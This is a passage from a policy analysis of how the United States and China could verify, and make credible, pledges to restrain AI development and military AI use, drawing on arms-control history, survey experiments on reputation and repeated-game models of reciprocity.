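| Oversight | Staff know of no forbidden project | What people know, including other secrets | Could start now | Small, loyal teams |
| Proof | A declared training run happened as described | Little, if the neutral data centre is secure | Pilots between cooperating partners | Runs the state never declared |
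| Infrastructure | Known chips did only the declared work | Activity levels, and more if security fails | Mostly still in development | Chips outside the system |

Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research, testing and engagement with governments and industry. Their paper gives negotiators a vocabulary that experts in both countries have accepted, though it does not commit either government to anything.

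### Finding what a state has not declared

Most of these devices are useful only at sites that inspectors already know about. A state could open all its declared data centres, pass every test, and train the forbidden model somewhere else. In Iran, an opposition group exposed secret nuclear work before inspectors found it.

Hidden data centres leave traces because they need thousands of specialised chips, large amounts of electricity and a way to get rid of heat. States could register chips as they leave the factory, then check at random that they are where their owners say they are. Satellite images could reveal unexplained power lines and cooling equipment, and staff could report what they had seen. A register would be much less reliable for chips sold before it existed. Patell and Guest warn that ruling out secret models might mean tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the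 United States, which would be far more intrusive than visiting a few sites.

Compliance is also harder to check if dangerous projects can be small. Baker and colleagues cover only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Harack and colleagues assume, more pessimistically, that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to watch those too. Since the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, the pessimistic assumption is safer for an agreement meant to last more than a year or two.

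A pause also becomes harder to monitor over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in which the most advanced systems stay frozen while the supply of compute keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a secret project can reach the frozen frontier, and the less time the other side has to respond after detecting it. Cooperation holds only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. In one of Gan's examples, it holds for 18.9 months. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that a pause should include a schedule for tightening inspections or limits on new chips.

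### Checking how a state uses AI in war

Inspectors who count chips learn very little about how an army uses a model. Harack and colleagues judge that detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons can be verified only to a "very limited" degree today, and still only to a "limited" degree after five years of serious effort. The weapons are mobile, armies keep them secret, and a drone looks the same whether a soldier or a program chooses its targets. A software update could transfer that choice from the soldier to the program after the inspectors had left. Baker and colleagues add that small AI systems may be enough for narrow military tasks, so a limit on large data centres would not cover them.

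This is a serious problem for the understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit. To check that humans are involved in military decisions, China and the United States would each need to observe the other's command posts during a war. The two armies could exchange their written procedures or watch each other's exercises, but that would only show what officers are supposed to do, not what a tired officer does with the four-hundredth target a machine recommends that day. Records of each decision would help if the other side could trust them, but an army would be unlikely to hand over its targeting records while it was still fighting.

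A promise about how an AI system will be used can still be worth making, but the government receiving it should not rely on detecting violations. It should ask whether the other side has its own reasons to keep humans in charge, such as the fear that a faulty system will attack friendly troops.

### What a halt would require

The most demanding verification plan is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement of November 2025, which aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Its drafters do not think a promise to halt would be enough alone. The agreement would move nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities, including those in clusters only slightly larger than 16 Nvidia H100s, and would back the rules with inspections and penalties.

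*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments could check compliance with a ban on AI research like the one in the draft. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and few people can currently advance the frontier, so inspectors would know roughly which machines and people to watch. But AI systems will probably take over more of the research. Although they would still need chips, inspectors could not interview them or expect them to defect.

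The drafters believe their plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but they concede that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the verification and enforcement measures in eight proposed agreements and finds that many policies recur. Specialists therefore seem to disagree less about the tools than about whether governments would accept them.

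McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, predicted that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and recommended a narrow dialogue alongside maximum pressure through export controls. NIPP doubts more generally that a hostile state will limit weapons it considers critical to its goals. Coe and Vaynman's theory gives a reason for doubt even if both sides are sincere, because the data centres that inspectors most need to enter may also be used for secret military and intelligence work.

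States have sometimes accepted more inspection than sceptics expected. The Soviet Union resisted inspections on its territory for decades. Yet under a 1987 treaty banning ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, it let American inspectors live outside one of its missile factories. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to transparency becoming less of a threat to security. But that treaty eliminated only one class of weapon and left both countries with thousands of others. A halt to superintelligence would open what may be either country's most valuable industry to inspectors, and neither government has shown that it would agree to that.

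Preparation could change what governments are willing to accept. On 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly if the political will appears. The United States and China could start with a register of new AI chips and a small, jointly guarded data centre for trial inspections, without first agreeing on a cap.

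## Estimate what a broken promise costs in reputation

Inspectors who find a breach can only report it. If nobody has the power to punish the state responsible, the report harms that state only when people think worse of it and act accordingly. Those people may be its own voters, the government that received the promise, or other governments that might deal with it later. Experiments suggest that each group reacts to a broken promise, but usually less strongly than politicians' talk of national credibility implies.

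### Voters at home

An audience cost is what a leader loses by going back on a public threat or promise, so it is one way of tying a leader's hands. Voters may think the leader has damaged the country's reputation or is incompetent. Fearon argued in 1994 that these costs make democracies' threats more believable, because a president who would be punished for backing down will not threaten lightly.

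Audience costs are hard to measure from history because leaders who fear them avoid making threats they might have to abandon. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) therefore used an experiment. American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out from the start, and in another the president threatened to send troops and then did nothing. The outcome was the same, but approval of the president was 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat. The drop was largest among politically active citizens, who have the most influence on policy.

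Tomz's preliminary evidence suggested that voters worried about their country's reputation. A later experiment, described in Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), casts doubt on this because Americans also disapproved of foreign leaders who backed down, even though those leaders had not affected America's reputation.

An AI pledge is a promise to hold back, so the more relevant case is a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) tested this case on 2,226 Americans, using a scenario very close to Tomz's. Some respondents also read that the president had changed course because of new information about American interests, and that military experts agreed.

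| What the president said first | What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| The US would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| The US would send troops | Stayed out | 29% |
| The US would send troops | Stayed out, citing new information | 65% |
| The US would send troops | Sent them | 53% |
| The US would stay out | Sent them | 41% |
| The US would stay out | Sent them, citing new information | 51% |

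The president lost 12 points for breaking the promise to stay out (53 against 41 percent), a little over half the loss from an empty threat. Citing new information removed nearly all of the 12-point loss. Levy and colleagues suspect that many respondents took "stay out" to mean "stay out for now", and so did not see joining later as a clear breach. A pledge with a stated duration would rule out that reading.

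Even the 12 points may not be reliable. When Makito Takei and Phil Paolino repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021, voters still punished empty threats but no longer punished a broken promise to stay out (*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, 2022). The public mood in 2021 may explain the difference, or the first result may have been due to chance.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, doubt that audience costs matter much outside surveys. They reviewed international crises since 1945 and found hardly any audience costs, and no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat to use it. They count the Suez crisis of 1956 as a case in which a democracy made a clear threat, backed down and escaped punishment. They argue that a survey draws attention to the broken threat, while news coverage may not. Defenders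 of the theory reply that audience costs are hard to see because leaders avoid them. But leaders do sometimes abandon a threat, and any punishment should then be visible.

Snyder and Borghard studied only threats, but one of their explanations also applies to promises. They argue that voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said before. Woodrow Wilson won re-election in 1916 as the president who had kept the United States out of the First World War. When he asked for a declaration of war the following April, Congress approved it by large majorities.

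Elections weaken audience costs further, because the leader who breaks a promise may not be the one who made it. Donald Trump had campaigned against the Iran nuclear deal, so he would have been inconsistent if he had stayed in it. Voters' dislike of inconsistency therefore does little to stop a new president from breaking a promise that he or she openly opposed.

*Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, a survey experiment by Takei and two colleagues, found that Americans expect a foreign leader who backs down from a threat to suffer at home. The 1,404 respondents expected this about equally for democracies and dictatorships. If officials think the same way, a Chinese leader's public pledge should not count for less than an American one just because China's leaders face no competitive elections. But the experiment measured beliefs about audience costs, which may be wrong, and it too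 was about threats.

### The government that received the promise

After a broken promise, the other side can refuse to believe the next one or demand more in return for it. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. When President Biden later tried to revive it, Iran asked for a guarantee that no future president would leave again, which he could not give. The breach had made it harder for him to negotiate, even though he had opposed it.

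A state can also lose a government's trust by how it treats other states. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), asked 1,028 Americans to imagine a crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers. China said it wanted peaceful relations if Washington agreed. Half the respondents read that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide another group of islands, and the rest read that it had pressed Vietnam for more. Everyone then judged how likely China was to challenge American forces in the region even if the United States recognised its claim.

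Respondents rated how likely China was to show restraint on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means as likely as not. Their average rating was 1.72 if China had pressed Vietnam and 2.06 if it had kept the deal. The difference of 0.34 is statistically significant, but it is only the difference between mild doubt and indecision. China's record accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in their answers. In a separate comparison, respondents' trust in China's assurance was 0.18 lower if China had military superiority in the region.

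Power can make it harder for a state that leads in AI to promise restraint credibly. Pauly, in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this the "assurance dilemma", in which the more credible a state's threat to punish is, the less credible its promise not to. Cebul and colleagues conclude that powerful states have a greater need for a reputation for restraint. They found no sign that the benefit of a good record depended on which state was stronger, but they tested only an ordinary regional advantage, which is far short of a decisive strategic advantage.

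### Other governments watching

A government may learn from a broken promise even if it had no stake in it. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 after repeatedly seeking assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow its leader, Muammar Gadhafi. In 2011 the United States joined the military intervention that helped bring him down. North Korea's foreign ministry promptly described Libya's disarmament as a trick to make the country defenceless. North Korea already had nuclear weapons and wanted to keep them, so Libya may have been more of an excuse than a lesson. But the argument was persuasive, and anyone asking North Korea to disarm has since had to answer it.

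In real cases it is hard to separate the penalty for breaking a promise from the penalty for the act itself, as with the sanctions Russia faced after seizing Crimea. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei, 2025) uses an experiment designed to separate them. In May 2024, 1,515 Americans read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half also read that this departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. The build-up was the same in both versions, so any difference in responses came from the broken commitment.

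| Country that broke its commitment | Fall in belief in its future commitments, on a scale from 1 to 4 | Fall in the share of respondents likely to believe them |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0.40 | 18 percentage points |
| Japan | 0.16 | 5 percentage points (not statistically significant) |

In Takei's survey, Americans forgave their ally much more readily than their rival. If the United States broke an AI pledge, its reputation might therefore suffer little in Britain or Japan but a good deal in China, although the survey covered only Americans.

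Takei also asked whether respondents supported the build-up, wanted to work with the government in question, and trusted that government or its citizens. Only three of these eight comparisons showed a significant fall, and none showed a larger fall for China than for Japan. The breach did not significantly reduce respondents' willingness to work with either government. That is sensible, since states often need to deal with governments they distrust, but it means that a government that breaks a promise may lose trust without losing much cooperation.

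Studies of real alliances report similar results. *The Costs of Reneging* (Gibler 2008) examined which pairs of states formed alliances and found that leaders who had violated earlier agreements were less likely to form new ones while they remained in office. If the bad reputation belongs to the leader, a successor may not inherit it, but Iran's demand for a guarantee from Biden shows that successors sometimes do. *Previous commitments & future promises*, a 2009 conference paper, looked at 60 states whose alliances had ended before 1950 and found that other states forgave violators that had acted under constraints they could not control. A government that broke an AI pledge would therefore have good reason to claim such a constraint.

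### How often states keep their word

The best-known figures on kept promises also come from alliances. Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell found in 2000 that states honoured their alliance commitments in war about 75 percent of the time. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) puts the figure at 50 percent.

The main difference is that the earlier study stopped in 1944, while Berkemeier and Fuhrmann continued to 2003. They found that states kept 66 percent of their commitments before 1945 and 22 percent afterwards. Updated data for the earlier period therefore lowers the rate by about 9 points, and adding the later wars lowers it by another 16. Large post-war alliances may partly explain the fall, since each member that stays out of a war can count as a separate failure.

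Berkemeier and Fuhrmann found that states honoured only 37 percent of non-aggression pacts, the closest of these commitments to an AI restraint pledge. That figure is not the chance that a state will keep a promise of restraint, because the data cover only promises tested by war and omit those that helped prevent one. Attackers may also choose victims whose allies look unreliable, which would make alliances seem weaker than they are.

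In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds found that states were more likely to violate an alliance when their power or their way of making policy had changed since they signed it. Major powers and non-democracies were also more likely to break their promises, perhaps because they lose less by doing so. Every state that could make an important AI pledge is a major power, or close to it, and AI may change their relative strength quickly. An adviser should therefore expect states to break AI pledges more often than they break alliance commitments on average.

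Summit pledges appear to do much better, but the scoring is generous. Research groups based at the University of Toronto have for years scored G7 and G20 members on selected commitments, and the long-run averages are above 70 percent. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none, and the groups convert the average to a percentage. If every member complied only partly, the score would be 50 percent. The G7's and G20's AI commitments have also mostly been to support principles, hold discussions or encourage good practice, so a high score on them would be another case of members keeping an easy promise.

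### Does reputation matter at all?

Some scholars think states pay little attention to one another's records. Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that people attribute behaviour they dislike to the other side's character, and behaviour they like to its circumstances. Mercer was writing about resolve, the willingness to stand firm, but his argument implies that a state would take a rival's broken promise of restraint as proof of treachery and assume that a rival that kept its promise had no choice. A state could then lose a good reputation with its rivals by breaking promises, but never earn one by keeping them.

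The experiments support part of this, since Americans did judge China more harshly than Japan for the same breach. The study of China and Vietnam does not establish that a rival can earn trust. It had no group that knew nothing about China's record, so it cannot show whether China gained trust by keeping its agreement or only lost it by breaking it.

Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in a crisis judge each other by present power and interests. Between 1958 and 1961, Khrushchev repeatedly demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin and let his deadlines pass. If reputation mattered, his threats should have become less believable. Press found that American and British officials kept taking them seriously because Soviet military power was growing.

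Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that Press and others were wrong to look for reputation's effects during crises, because each side has already considered the other's record in deciding whether to start one. They found that states that had backed down in earlier disputes were more likely to face new challenges. Those states may also be weaker in unmeasured ways, so the finding does not prove that their reputation was the cause.

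Both sides could be right about different decisions. A government that fears for its survival will closely examine what its rival can do and would gain, as Press argues. A government considering a routine agreement has less at stake and may rely on the other state's record. This suggests reputation will help most with modest AI promises, such as reporting incidents or keeping humans in charge of particular weapons, and least with a promise not to use overwhelming power. However, nearly all of this research is about resolve, and there is much less on whether states gain anything from a record of keeping promises of restraint.

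### What carries over to AI

Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the breach seemed to benefit the United States. The experiments give this view some support. A president could also easily excuse the breach by citing secret intelligence that China was cheating, or an unexpected AI advance that made the old limit dangerous, and voters could check neither claim. Voters are more likely to hold a president to a pledge if they want the restraint for its own sake. For example, a president who handed nuclear launch decisions to a machine might face outrage even if no one remembered a promise to China.

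A secret breach costs nothing in reputation until it becomes known. Suppose that being trusted is worth *w* a year to state A, that a known breach destroys a fraction *q* of that value for good, and that A values each year at δ times the year before. The reputational cost of a breach that everyone learns of at once is then

*q* × *w* / (1 − δ)

Suppose *w* is 10, δ is 0.9 and *q* is 0.2, which makes the cost 20. This value of *q* is close to the fall in belief that Takei found for China, though nobody knows how a survey answer translates into lost agreements. If A would gain 15 by secretly training a forbidden model, it keeps its promise only in the first of these cases.

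| What A expects | Reputational cost to A |
|---|---|
| Everyone learns of the breach at once | 20 |
| Everyone learns of it after five years | 12 |
| There is an even chance that anyone ever learns of it | 10 |
| Everyone learns at once, but AI has made others' trust worth a tenth as much to A | 2 |

The last case is the most worrying. Patell and Guest point out that a state with a decisive strategic advantage might no longer need other states' cooperation, or might care less about what they think. They still expect reputation to matter somewhat, since the United States might prefer being an admired and prosperous country to being a hated ruler of the world. But they doubt this would make a promise credible without other supports.

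If A expects AI to make it dominant, damage to its reputation will deter it less, even if that expectation is wrong. Its leaders may break a limit on training because they think the resulting model will protect them from the consequences. An adviser in B should therefore consider what A's leaders believe AI will do for them, as well as what it is likely to do.

A drafter can still, with little effort, increase the damage a breach does to a state's reputation. If the parties announce the pledge in identical texts, more people could notice a breach, and if they invite other states to join, those states have a reason to care about one. The text could also require any party that leaves to announce it and publish its reasons. A state that secretly exceeded the limit would then break this requirement too, and that second breach would be plainer. These steps wouldn't stop a state that expected to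 dominate the others, but they could help deter one that still expected to need them.

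## Make each side's restraint depend on the other's

A government that receives a promise can make its own restraint conditional on the other side's, so it does not have to rely on what others will think of a state that breaks its promise. If China limits its training runs only for as long as the United States does, the United States would lose the Chinese limit by breaking its own. This reciprocity can substitute for an enforcer because each side punishes the other by resuming what it would have liked to do anyway.

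Reciprocity works only between states that expect to keep dealing with each other. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) made the standard illustration, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, famous. In a version for AI, two states decide every quarter whether to keep a limit on training. The table shows one state's payoff for a quarter.

| | The other state keeps the limit | The other state breaks it |
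|---|---|---|
| It keeps the limit | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| It breaks the limit | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the two sides met only once, each would do better by breaking the limit whatever the other did, so both would break it and get 1 each instead of 3.

### How long a breach can go unnoticed

When the game repeats, each state also cares about later quarters. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next quarter compared with this one. A low δ may mean that its leaders are impatient or doubt the arrangement will last. Each state keeps to the limit until it discovers a breach, and then abandons the limit for good.

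If discovery takes *k* quarters, a cheat gets T for *k* quarters and P ever after. Adding up the weighted payoffs gives

keeping the limit: R / (1 − δ)

breaking it: [T × (1 − δᵏ) + P × δᵏ] / (1 − δ)

Keeping the limit is at least as good when R ≥ T − δᵏ × (T − P), which rearranges to

δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the payoffs in the table, the right side is 2/4, or 0.5. If δ is 0.9, then δ⁶ is 0.53 and δ⁷ is 0.48, so restraint holds if a breach goes unnoticed for six quarters but fails if it goes unnoticed for seven. Raising T, the payoff from cheating, from 5 to 9 cuts the tolerable delay from six quarters to two.

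Unpredictable checks do better than this suggests. It is enough for the other state to have a one-in-nine chance of discovering the breach each quarter. Discovery would then take nine quarters on average, but the cheating state would also risk early discovery, which would hurt it most.

The game has another stable outcome, in which neither state ever holds back. If each expects the other to race, it makes sense for both to race. Reciprocity can sustain restraint once restraint has begun, but one side may have to hold back first.

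### The nuclear cuts of 1991–92

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, take nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines, and cut its stock of nuclear gravity bombs by about two-thirds. Mikhail Gorbachev largely matched this eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin repeated the Soviet pledge for Russia in January 1992. Sokov and Potter explain in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that these parallel statements gave no starting figures and did not provide for inspections or data exchanges. Gorbachev had proposed talks on a binding treaty with verification, but the US government was not ready for them and the Soviet Union soon collapsed.

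The cuts were nevertheless deeper than any treaty has achieved. NTI, an American non-profit, estimates that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons, while Sokov and Potter say at least 25,000. The gap shows how little outsiders could establish. Russia says it eliminated 75 percent of the Soviet stock, but it has never said how large the stock was.

The two sides also disagreed about what they had promised. Some of the naval weapons were to go into "central storage", which the United States took to mean sites far from ship and aircraft bases. Russia took the term to mean any store run by the defence ministry department in charge of warheads, even one at a naval base.

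Reciprocity probably did not sustain these promises. In October 2004 Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound, and called the pledges a gesture of goodwill. Sokov and Potter think it probably finished the cuts anyway, two or three years later. Both countries had their own reasons to get rid of these weapons. The Cold War was over, and both feared that Moscow would lose control of warheads as the Soviet Union broke up, so in the game's terms T was probably no higher than R.

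The method worked less well for weapons that the two countries valued more. In 2001 President George W. Bush offered to cut the American arsenal by two-thirds without a formal agreement. President Putin agreed to match the cut but wanted a treaty, and he got one, though it was very short. In 2013 President Obama suggested a joint declaration lowering each side's limit to 1,000 strategic warheads. Moscow refused to discuss it without also discussing missile defence and long-range conventional weapons.

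### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a competitive advantage (Mattis 2015, *Lingering Questions over the U.S.–China Cyber Affirmation*). American officials believed China was committing such theft on a large scale. The promise left both governments free to spy for military or diplomatic purposes.

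The United States maintained that it did not steal secrets for its companies, so it had no comparable restraint to withdraw if China cheated. It could, however, withhold punishment. That April, Obama had created a power to impose sanctions for hacking, and in the weeks before Xi's visit newspapers reported that the Obama administration was preparing to use it.

Hacking did fall, but the promise itself cannot explain most of the drop. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. It recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Lawfare notes that the monthly count was already below ten by autumn 2015, and NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* reports that the steepest drop came in the summer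 before the summit. The threat of sanctions might explain part of the fall.

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) offers other explanations. Xi was bringing military hackers under central control, and his anti-corruption campaign targeted officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Security companies had exposed Chinese operations in 2013, and the United States had indicted five army officers in May 2014. Some of the theft may also have continued undetected. The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* mentions suspicions that the hackers had moved on to targets in other countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015* cites unnamed officials who said much of the work had shifted from the army to the Ministry of State Security. FireEye relied largely on what it saw in its customers' networks, so its count would have missed hackers who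 had become more careful.

Even detected intrusions were hard to classify. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. To prove a breach, Washington would have had to show that the Chinese government knew about the intrusions and meant to help Chinese firms. In April 2018, the think tank CNAS (2018) still found fairly little evidence of blatant violations, and suggested that the word "knowingly" had encouraged China to make its involvement easier to deny.

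American officials became more definite later that year. In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December the Justice Department charged two men it linked to the Ministry of State Security and said their hacking broke the 2015 promise. China denied the charges. By then the United States had already put tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods, partly over the theft of technology, so it had less left to threaten China with.

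### New START after its expiry

New START, a treaty signed in 2010, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. According to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026), it also limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total.

The inspections ended before the limits did. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Russia refused to resume inspections after a pause for the pandemic and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas that June. Both countries said they would keep to the limits. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, an American report later said that Russia might have exceeded the warhead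 limit by a small number for parts of 2024. A few extra warheads would have given Russia little advantage, and the United States did not abandon the limits over them.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty ended, without verification. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that President Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump said he wanted a better one. Six days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. The United States made no matching promise, and a senior U.S. official pointed out that it could deploy weapons it held in reserve.

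Relations have not improved much since. By August the two countries had gone six months without arms control, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In November Russia and its allies formally expressed regret that Russia's proposal had failed, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but that their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals. The next day the Russian deputy foreign minister Sergey Ryabkov saw no grounds for saying that arms control talks would resume, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026).

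It is unclear whether Russia still stands by Lavrov's conditional promise. Ten months without a known build-up would be weak evidence that it does, because satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, told the Senate that Russia could load extra warheads faster than the United States if the United States started to expand its arsenal. That risk gives Washington a reason to stay near the old limits even though it has promised nothing.

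### Responding to a suspected breach

Lavrov's condition does not specify what Russia would do if it only suspected that the United States was 20 warheads over the limit. Abandoning the limit for good, as the states in the game do, is dangerous when suspicions can be wrong. If there is a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each quarter, an agreement between two states that both comply has only a 36 percent chance of lasting five years.

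A state could instead suspend its restraint for a fixed time and then return to the agreement. The suspension has to be long enough to cancel what the other side gained by cheating. With the earlier payoffs and a δ of 0.9, the required length depends heavily on how soon the state responds.

| Quarters of cheating before the response | Shortest suspension that makes cheating unprofitable |
|---|---|
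| 1 | 2 quarters |
| 2 | 3 quarters |
| 4 | 8 quarters |
| 6 | 21 quarters |
| 7 | No suspension is long enough |

Fast detection therefore lets states respond mildly, which makes mistakes less harmful. Consulting before responding also reduces mistakes but takes time. If one side discovers a breach after a year and spends another six months in consultations while the cheating continues, the suspension it needs grows from two years to more than five. A pledge should therefore set a deadline for the accused state to answer and specify which precautions the accuser may take in the meantime.

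A state can respond to another's withdrawal in steps, as Iran did after the United States left the nuclear deal. From May 2019 to January 2020, Iran announced a further reduction in its compliance about every 60 days. The intervals gave the other parties time to respond, and Iran could have reversed most of the early steps. But the steps did not bring the sanctions relief Iran wanted.

### The Standing Consultative Commission and the Krasnoyarsk radar

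The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission for such questions in 1972, alongside the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. Its delegations met privately in Geneva at least twice a year and could settle a dispute only by agreeing.

The commission was useful when a suspicion was mistaken or the suspected state had little to lose by changing its conduct. In 1973 the United States noticed new Soviet silos that seemed to breach the limit on missile launchers. Moscow answered that they were launch-control posts, and American intelligence eventually agreed. The Soviet Union complained that shelters over American silos hid work on the missiles inside. The United States denied that it meant to hide the work, but cut the size of the shelters by almost half in 1977.

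A much harder case began in 1983, when American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because an inland radar could help guide a nationwide missile defence. This one was far from the coast and faced north-east across Siberia. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

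The commission made no progress. President Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that the radar was almost certainly a violation, and a year later he called it a violation without qualification. The Soviet Union accused the United States of breaking the same treaty with its radars in Greenland and Britain, and in 1985 offered to stop building if the Americans stopped upgrading those, but Washington refused. In September 1987 Moscow let members of Congress visit the site, and it halted construction the next month. The United States then said it would sign no new strategic arms treaty until the radar was gone. Moscow agreed in September 1989 to dismantle it, and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted a month later that it had been an open violation.

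The United States never built a forbidden radar of its own in response, and it stayed in the ABM Treaty until 2002. It could wait because the Soviet radar was unfinished and would have been of little use for defence without many more interceptors. Waiting also turned out to be wise, since accounts from former Soviet officials indicate that Moscow chose the site mainly to close a gap in its early-warning network cheaply. Leaving the treaty in 1983 would have been a response to a missile defence that the Soviet Union was not building. The radar was dismantled partly because Gorbachev wanted new arms agreements, which Washington could withhold.

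Consultation also requires both sides to turn up. New START had a similar commission, which could hold special sessions if either side asked, but Wasil and colleagues report that Russia had refused to meet in it since October 2021. The new US-China channel for AI incidents might develop into such a forum if the two governments agree on what counts as an incident. Consultation would have to be much faster than in the 1980s, since a forbidden training run could be over in months.

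### Unequal and irreversible concessions

The condition for restraint has to hold for each state separately. If one state expects to do well in an open race, its P might be 2.5 instead of 1, and it would then keep the limit only if the other could discover a breach within two quarters. If it expects to win the race outright, its P may exceed R, and the other's threat to resume racing will not restrain it.

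Equal limits may also constrain the two sides unequally. A compute cap set just above what China can obtain would restrain only the United States, while a cap set far below that level could preserve an American lead. Nuclear negotiators have the same difficulty with arsenals of different sizes. The Arms Control Association quotes Trump as saying that when he asks China to stop building nuclear weapons, the Chinese ask whether he will give up 2,000 of his.

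Reciprocity also requires each side to keep something it can withdraw. Ukraine had nothing left to withhold once its last warheads had gone to Russia. In an AI agreement, a state that destroyed its chips or handed over a model's weights would be in a similar position. A state that switched its chips off under seal could turn them on again, but this also makes it easier to cheat quickly. Where a concession cannot be reversed, each side can make it in small steps and wait for the other to match each one, as Russia and Ukraine did with warheads and reactor fuel.

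A fixed end date weakens reciprocity too. If both states are sure that a pledge will lapse in 2032, neither risks losing the other's future restraint by cheating in the last quarter. Each will expect the other to cheat then, which removes the reason to hold back in the quarter before, and so on back to the start. Governments rarely reason so far ahead, but a pledge would be safer if it continued until one side gave a year's notice, or if it renewed by default.

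### A breach that ends the game

The calculation so far assumes a state that cheats will eventually suffer when the other side stops holding back. That assumption fails if the cheating state gains a decisive strategic advantage before anyone notices, because its rival would resume racing too late to change the outcome.

Even a small chance of winning a decisive advantage before the other side responds can undo the bargain. Suppose a side that cheats gets a payoff of 10 a quarter forever if it wins such an advantage, and otherwise falls back to 1 a quarter once the other side responds. If the response comes after two quarters, restraint survives only if the chance of winning by then is at most 17 percent. If it comes after six quarters, the limit is below 3 percent. As with reputation, restraint depends on the potential cheat's own estimate of that chance.

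Reciprocity can still support a limit on training if the other side would notice a breach in time to catch up. But a side with a decisive advantage would no longer need its rival's restraint, so the threat of withdrawing that restraint could not hold it to a promise not to abuse the advantage.

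## Two AI pledges judged step by step

A pledge can be strong at one step and weak at another. The Shenzhen understanding that humans stay involved in major military decisions is almost impossible to check, but both governments probably want to comply. A limit on AI training would be easier to check but much more tempting to break.

### What would break the Shenzhen understanding

Because Bessent left "major" and "involved" undefined, only an extreme case would clearly break the understanding, such as an AI system starting a campaign that no officer had ordered. A general who spends ten seconds approving a machine's plan is still involved. Governments can disavow a war started by a machine as easily as they can disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that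 they find the latter relatively easy, although they have made no formal commitment to renounce such an algorithm.

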